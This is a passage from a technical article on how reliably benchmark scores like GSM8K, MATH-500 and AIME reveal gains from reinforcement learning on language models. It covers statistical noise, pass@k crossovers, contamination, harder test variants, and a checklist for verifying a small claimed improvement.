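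| Test and score | Standard error of one score | Detectable difference, separate samples | Detectable difference, paired problems | Points left to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K at 95% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5 |
| MATH-500 at 95% | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 30-problem AIME at 50% | 9.1 | 36 | 26 | 50 |
| 30-problem AIME at 95% | 4.0 | 16 | 11 | 5 |

The paired column accounts for both models answering the same problems. Problems that both solve or both fail cancel out, so only those on which they disagree add noise. The column assumes half as many disagreements as two unrelated models with these scores would have. The real number varies, and researchers can count it if they keep the individual answers. All the figures are approximate because the standard error shrinks as a score rises.

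If a model already scores 95% on GSM8K, a new method would have to fix about half of the remaining real, correctable mistakes for a paired comparison to reliably detect the improvement, or about 70% for an unpaired one. MATH-500 is less sensitive because it has fewer problems. On a single AIME, even a perfect score would not be clearly better than 95%.

Difficulty alone doesn't make a test sensitive to improvement. A model that scores 50% on the AIME has much more room to improve than one with a nearly full score on an easier test, but only a very large gain can be distinguished from noise.

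### Why 32 rollouts per problem remove only part of the error

Researchers often answer the small size of the AIME by averaging many rollouts per problem. This reduces the luck of individual attempts, but it does not reduce the luck of which 30 problems are on the exam. With m rollouts per problem and a solve rate p<sub>i</sub> on problem i, the squared standard error is

(variance of p<sub>i</sub> + average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)/m) / n

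Only the second term shrinks as m grows. Suppose a model solves ten AIME problems 10% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 90% of the time. Its expected score is 50%. The standard error is 9.1 points with one rollout per problem and 6.1 with 32, and more rollouts cannot bring it below 6.0.

The same reasoning applies to the difference between two models, because a method may help on some problems and hurt on others. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) calculated how best to allocate about a million rollouts when comparing a trained model with its starting model. The chance of detecting a loss was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 rollouts per problem for each model, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 rollouts per problem.

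With enough rollouts, researchers can tell which of two models is better on a particular set of 30 problems. A claim about a training method also covers other problems and other training runs. If researchers train each method once and average 32 rollouts, they get precise scores for the two trained models but can't tell how much of the difference came from chance variation in training.

### Gains that shrank on re-evaluation

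Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary when the model stays the same. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent attempts at 30 fixed problems can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation in their main results for the 2024 AIME is 8.9 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

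The same 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME also varied with hardware, by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. A published gain of a few points can therefore come from testing two models under slightly different conditions.

The team then tested many published models under one procedure. In a position paper that September, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did something similar, with 32 rollouts per problem and the same generation limits and answer checker for every model. The two groups' results for the 2024 AIME agree fairly well.

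| Model after reinforcement learning | Reported | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, 1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| STILL-3, 1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| Polaris, 7B | 72.6% | 66.5% | |
| DAPO, 32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | |

The three smallest models all started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. Open-RS3's reported score is 18 points higher than that, but its scores in the two re-evaluations are only 1 or 2 points higher. DeepScaleR's re-evaluated scores are 8 to 10 points higher. DeepScaleR also improved on R1-Distill-1.5B by 8.0 points on the 2025 AIME and by 2.9 on MATH-500, where R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with robust gains across the tests.

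Gains on MATH-500 held up better when training started from base models, though part of any such gain comes from better answer formatting. Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising the MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%. The score rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on the 2024 AIME but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on the 2025 AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to older tests. It is also consistent with the completion tests, which found memorized problems only from the 2024 exam. But the starting model scored much lower on the 2025 exam, so those problems may have been too hard for the training to help.

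Tu and colleagues argue mainly that a trained model and its starting model should get the same number of attempts per problem. If the trained model gets many attempts and the starting model gets one, some of the measured gain comes from the extra attempts rather than the training. They recommend plotting both models' accuracy against the number of attempts, with at least three seeds and confidence intervals.

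However, they are wrong to attribute STILL-3's high reported score to averaging over 64 attempts. They say this inflates a score compared with a single attempt, but both have the same expected value, and their own procedure averages 32 attempts. Differences in prompts, sampling settings or token limits are more likely causes.

In their results, a 1.5-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scored 92.0% on MATH problems, almost exactly the reported 91.9%, while its scores on two other math tests differed from the reported ones by 6 and 9 points. Scores near the maximum are easy to reproduce partly because they have little room to vary, so close agreement there is not evidence that the test can distinguish between methods.

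### Pass@k and what the starting model could already do

When single-attempt accuracy is close to 100%, researchers can look at which problems a model can solve at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k with k in the hundreds.

On every math test, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

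With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck. On the AIME, 256 random guesses of a whole number from 0 to 999 would include the correct answer 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful rollouts on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, they found 25 problems that the base model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time, and 24 of these had at least one rollout with valid reasoning. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. Guessing therefore does not explain much of the result on GSM8K, though the check on the AIME covered only a handful of problems.

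Yang asked whether the crossings are statistically real. The usual way to estimate pass@k is to draw n rollouts, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a single success in 128 rollouts, the estimate is 0.5 at k = 64 and 1 at k = 128. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve can therefore depend on single rollouts, and neighboring points reuse the same ones, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires a significant lead for the trained model at one k and a significant deficit at a larger k, with an error band that covers the whole curve.

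Yang re-evaluated four pairs of models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. All four pairs of curves crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74, but only one pair narrowly passed the test for a crossing, and it failed after correction for multiple comparisons. The re-evaluation did not use Minerva, so it does not cover the 9-point gap there. Failing the test is weak evidence that no crossing exists. For another pair, Yang estimated that a real crossing of the fitted size would pass only 14% of the time.

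On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, crossings appeared in two of four pairs of models. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead of its starting model with one attempt per problem (k = 1) and 2.0 points behind with 128 attempts. ProRL, an NVIDIA model trained for unusually long, showed a similar result. The other two pairs, both with 7-billion-parameter models, showed no significant loss. The token limit can determine whether a crossing appears, because starting models often write longer answers. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and the crossing disappeared.

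The losses came from a minority of problems. Before ProRL's training, the model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 rollouts. Afterwards it solved the first in 105 rollouts and the second in none. Of the problems the starting models could solve, 2% to 3% collapsed like the second, with the trained models usually repeating one wrong answer. Hard problems became easier on average, so the crossings do not mean that training makes all hard problems harder.

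*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also reports that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems hid the gains. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A problem with a constant solve rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of looking unsolvable in one set of 256 rollouts and a 40% chance of looking solvable in the next.

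Later work mostly finds that the answer depends on the model and the problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the curves cross if and only if training lowers the solve rates of a dense group of very hard problems. Yue and colleagues' results and the reports of wider reach after long training could therefore both be correct for the models they tested. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that training mostly sharpens existing abilities on problems a model often solves and may add new behavior on problems near the edge of its ability.

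Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety, but they compared models only up to k = 10, and most of the crossings occur at much higher k. Their figures do show the lead shrinking, from 9.0 points at one attempt to 0.2 at ten for DeepScaleR on the 2024 AIME.

When scores are near the ceiling, pass@k can't settle whether training lets a model solve new problems. If the starting model solves every problem at least once in 256 attempts, the trained model can only match or fall below that score, so the comparison is certain to show no gain from training.

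GSM8K comes close to this. The 25 problems that Yue and colleagues' base model rarely solved make up 2% of the test, and they include most of the problems on which a large k could change the result. Flawed problems are also more likely to end up in such a group, because a sound solution often doesn't match a wrong reference answer. On those flawed problems, a model with more varied wrong answers is more likely to match the reference, which raises its pass@k without reflecting greater ability.

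### Reading a result of no difference

Finding no clear difference between two scores limits how large the true difference could be. In Verma's GSM8K run, Qwen3-4B's score rose about 0.2 points from 94.6% between steps 100 and 250. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval of −1.5 to +1.9 points for the change. At most about 3.8 points of improvement were still possible, so the extra training could have corrected half of the remaining real mistakes without producing a statistically clear gain. Comparing the individual answers would narrow the interval.

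The result shows that the extra 150 steps did no serious damage to the model's grade-school arithmetic. A nearly full test can still detect such damage, because the score has much more room to fall than to rise. The model may still have been improving on harder problems, which GSM8K does not contain, so the result doesn't show that it had stopped learning. Like a training log, the result also can't separate skill from prior exposure to the problems.

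The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 2 points lower on GSM8K with AdaBack than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The interval for AdaBack's advantage runs from −5.4 to +1.4 points, which rules out all but a small benefit on GSM8K problems for those two trained models. A full test can't explain this result, because the scores had more than 25 points of room to rise. The cause must be either the training, where the reward was already at its maximum, or the luck of a single run.

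## Tests on which a gain can still appear

Researchers need harder problems to compare training methods on a model that already solves nearly all of a test, and new problems if the model may have trained on that test. Most replacements for GSM8K and MATH-500 are either harder or new, but not both.

| Change | Does it remove ease? | Does it remove exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Join two old problems into one | Yes | No |
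| Rewrite the numbers in base 7 | Yes | Partly |
| Change the names and numbers | Hardly | It removes memorized answers but not familiar methods |
| Use problems written after the model's release | Only if the new problems are hard | Mostly |
| Use a model with public training data | No | No, but researchers can search for it |

### GSM8K in base 7 and in pairs

Amani and colleagues made two harder versions of GSM8K. In Base-7 GSM8K, they rewrote every number in base 7. For example, in one problem Victor buys 3 pages at $8 each and pays with $84. In base 7, the price becomes 11, the payment becomes 150, and the change is 114 instead of 60. The team dropped fewer than 1,000 problems that required division, because simple fractions can have endless digits in base 7 (one half is 0.333...). Tensor-2 GSM8K joins two of the original problems, with their solutions, into one longer problem.

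The table gives the final test accuracy of the Llama base models, in percent, with the 3B model's GSM8K scores for comparison.

| Training | GSM8K, 3B | Base-7, 1B | Base-7, 3B | Tensor-2, 1B | Tensor-2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 63.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then ordinary RL | 72.7 | 14.4 | 45.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |
| AdaBack | 73.3 | 18.4 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 49.2 |
| SFT, then AdaBack | 70.7 | 24.5 | 49.9 | 11.3 | 42.2 |

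For the 3B model, the better AdaBack run beat the better ordinary run by 0.6 points on GSM8K, 4.5 on Base-7 and 6.5 on Tensor-2. Tensor-2 reuses the GSM8K problems, so if earlier exposure to them had hidden AdaBack's benefit on GSM8K, it should have hidden it on Tensor-2 as well. Difficulty is therefore the better explanation for the different gains. Pairing the problems accounts for about two-thirds of the drop from 72.7% on GSM8K to 42.7% on Tensor-2, since a model that solves 72.7% of single problems would solve about 53% of random pairs.

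Base 7 is weaker evidence because it makes the problems both harder and less familiar. The model probably saw base 7 in pretraining, since number bases are a common topic in competition mathematics, although Amani and colleagues describe it as a format the model never saw there.

These are single scores without error bars, and a different AdaBack run did best on each version. Room to improve also doesn't guarantee a gain. After supervised fine-tuning, AdaBack scored slightly lower than the ordinary method on Tensor-2, even though both were more than 50 points below the maximum.

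The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning scored 0.0% on Tensor-2, while its GSM8K score predicts about 41%. Weak arithmetic can't explain this gap. Perhaps the model almost never gave an answer in the form the program accepted, and so had no correct rollouts to learn from.

### The same problems with different numbers

A milder change is to keep a problem's structure but replace its names and numbers, so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Scores fell across the 25 models they tested, and they took this as a sign that language models are limited in logical reasoning.

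Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models. They estimated a separate difficulty for each template, because 50 versions of one problem are not independent of each other. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in this analysis. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. However, the test could have missed some real declines, because a score of 90% on the 100 original problems has a standard error of 3 points.

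Strong newer models lose little accuracy when only a problem's numbers change, so their scores stay close to the maximum. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 1.3 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.9 points lower. The two models lost 3.8 and 4.2 points on GSM-Plus, which Kocyigit and Yildirim also used. Its edits include distracting information and changed operations as well as new numbers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of alteration to GSM-Symbolic's 100 source problems. When the alteration was distracting context, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed.

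Singh and colleagues went further and rewrote the stories while keeping the calculations and answers. In one problem, a spreading plague becomes a spreading rumor. GPT-5 scored 2.6 points lower on the rewritten GSM8K problems and 9.1 points lower on the rewritten GSM-Plus problems. But the team had first tested the rewrites on three other models. They kept every rewrite on which the three models' answers differed and discarded many on which the answers matched. This selection is a reasonable way to restore room for improvement, but it favors hard problems, so the drop is poor evidence of memorization.

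*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) changed the numbers in competition problems and tested models trained by reinforcement learning. In one problem, two cyclists start 45 miles apart and ride toward each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The answer is the distance the first has covered when they meet, 27 miles. The template replaces the speeds with x and 30 − x, so at 10 and 20 miles per hour the answer is 15 miles.

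They report that the trained models' scores fell by an average of 48% on problems from the 2023 AMC and 73% on the 2025 AIME. These figures use a strict score, which counts a problem only if the model solves all of its versions, usually five. This score falls even without memorization, because a model that solves each of five versions 80% of the time, independently, would solve all five only 33% of the time. The loose score, the average accuracy over all versions, allows a fairer comparison. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model scored 51.7% on the original problems, 29.8% under the strict score and 50.9% under the loose one.

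The loose scores also show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning remains when the numbers in the problems change. The next table lists each trained model's score minus its starting model's score.

| Trained model and test | Gain on original problems (points) | Gain with changed numbers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero 7B, AMC 2023 | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| Oat-Zero 7B, AIME 2024 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
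| Oat-Zero 7B, AIME 2025 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| DAPO 32B, AMC 2023 | 58.9 | 58.3 |
| DAPO 32B, AIME 2024 | 42.9 | 43.0 |
| DAPO 32B, AIME 2025 | 33.8 | 29.4 |

Five of the six gains are almost as large when the problems' numbers are changed, so recall of stored answers can't be their main source. The exception is Oat-Zero's gain on the 2024 AIME. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reproduce several problems from that exam from memory, but the difference is fewer than three problems, so it could also be chance. Part of every gain may still come from answer format or familiar solution methods, since changing the numbers doesn't affect either.

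### Problems newer than the model

Testing a model on problems written after its release avoids most prior exposure. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on math competitions within days of the event.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used the scores of human contestants to correct for differences in difficulty between exams. A model that matches the top 10% of students on the 2025 AIME should also match the top 10% on the 2024 exam. Many models exceeded this prediction for 2024, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40. The excess was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data. The correction assumes that whatever makes an exam harder for students also makes it harder for models.

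A lower score on new problems can have causes other than memorization. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% on the 2025 exam. The model reached a final answer on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and all of its final answers to the new problems were correct. The paper concludes that memorization does not explain the lower score. But a model may finish more often on familiar problems because it remembers how to solve them, so the finishing rates don't rule out memorization.

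Reinforcement learning can produce gains on new problems too. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a method that trains a model against distractions the model itself generates. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 5.3% to 17.8% on the 2026 AIME, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 31.9% to 39.4% on the February 2026 HMMT. Both competitions took place after the starting models were released, so recall from pretraining is very unlikely. The 2026 AIME is also hard enough to show the smaller gains of a weak model.

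Even a new exam can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found this for 8 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, mostly the easier ones. Once an exam is public, its problems soon enter training sets. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems with the public DAPO training set and found that 53 overlapped. After removing these and two that overlapped with its validation data, it kept 6 of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 but 74 of the 75 from 2024 to 2026. *Concise-9B* (November 2026) kept only 23 of the 30 problems from the February 2026 AIME after removing duplicates and overlaps with its training data.

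The strongest models saturate new exams even faster. In 2025, *MathArena* predicted that contests whose problems each have a single final answer might saturate as early as 2026. The project's update, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the 2026 HMMT. By then, the project had stopped maintaining every competition from its first paper except Project Euler, a website that keeps adding problems.

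MathArena also built a harder test, Apex, from 12 competition problems that no model it tried in August 2025 could solve. Nine months later the best score was 80%. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends the AIME and HMMT mainly for smaller models and for measuring the effect of new methods. Most reinforcement learning experiments on GSM8K and MATH are of that kind.

### Models with public training data

Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers can search it for exposure to test problems, whereas with most models they can only infer exposure from behavior. *Olmo 3* includes a setup called RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model using 13,300 math problems. The team removed problems that overlapped with the tests or the pretraining data, as well as problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts. They also chose a simple prompt that suited the base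 model and removed special answer formatting from the test prompts.

This design deals with saturation, answer format and exposure to the training problems in one experiment. The model's accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Its pass@32 also rose, so training did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve in a few tries.

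Public data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data. The reinforcement learning set for the instruct model contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

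Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test problem but teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in another, CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The team did not check any math benchmark, so RL-Zero's training problems could still have reworded copies in the pretraining data.

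Their training experiments also cast doubt on the common check of comparing a model's scores on leaked and unleaked problems from the same benchmark. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other. A leak can therefore raise scores on problems that did not leak, so a cleaner comparison uses problems from another source.

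### Checking a claimed gain of two points

Suppose a paper reports that a 4-billion-parameter model scores 94% on GSM8K when trained with method B and 92% when trained with GRPO. The difference is about 26 of the 1,319 test problems.

**Solve rates.** Before any training, the researchers generate 16 rollouts for each training and test problem, using the same prompt. If the model solves most training problems in all 16, the two methods have little to learn from, and the comparison needs other training problems. A strong model is likely to do this on public problems, as Lu and colleagues found with gpt-oss-120b. If the model starts at 95% on the training split and 85% on the test split, it has probably trained on the training split before, though equal scores don't rule out earlier exposure.

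**Format.** The researchers grade both trained models strictly and leniently, and count the answers that the token limit cut off. Suppose the lenient scores are 94.2% for GRPO and 94.3% for B. Then B has taught the answer format more reliably, but there is no sign that it has taught more mathematics.

**Overlap.** If the model's training data is public, they search it for copied and reworded problems. Otherwise, they run a completion test on the base model with both splits. They also check any data that only B uses. For example, if B has a stronger model write extra training problems, some may be reworded test problems, which would give B an advantage over GRPO.

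**An unsaturated subset.** Next they select the test problems that the starting model solved in 1 to 15 of its 16 attempts, and remove any with wrong reference answers. If 200 problems remain and the whole gain comes from them, the gain on this subset is 13 points. Both figures come from the same 26 problems, so the evidence is hardly stronger than before, but it shows where B helps.

Selecting the problems that the GRPO model got wrong would bias the comparison against it. Suppose both trained models solve a problem 90% of the time. If the subset includes that problem only when the GRPO model fails, the GRPO model scores 0% on it and B's model scores 90% on average, although they are equally good at it.

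Two new tests are needed. The first checks for prior exposure, using new word problems as hard as GSM8K's. It needs about 1,300 problems, because a smaller set could easily miss a gain of 2 points. The second leaves room for improvement by using problems from several recent competitions on which the starting model scores perhaps 20% to 60%.

**Seeds and model families.** If researchers train each method five times and the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.5, so a gain of 2 points is clear. With one run per method, the standard error would be 1.1, and the same gain could be luck. Significance tests should treat problems, not rollouts, as the unit, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does. Both methods should get the same number of rollouts and the same amount of tuning. Researchers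 should then repeat the comparison with a Llama or OLMo model and add runs with random rewards.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears under lenient grading | B teaches the answer format more reliably |
| The gain appears on GSM8K but not on equally hard new problems | B's advantage depends on earlier exposure to GSM8K |
| The gain appears on old and new word problems but not on competition problems | B makes the model more reliable at grade-school problems, without wider benefit |
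| The gain appears on all three tests | B improves the model's mathematics more than GRPO does |
| The gain appears only on competition problems | GSM8K was too easy to show the difference |
| The gain appears only in Qwen models | B depends on something in Qwen's earlier training |
| Random rewards produce a similar gain | The gain does not depend on learning which answers are correct |

The second result is the hardest to establish, because new problems are never exactly as hard as old ones. A model with public training data can help. If a search of that data finds no GSM8K problems, original or reworded, the model should score about the same on both sets. If it scores lower on the new set, those problems are probably harder, and researchers have to allow for that before they attribute a lower score to exposure.
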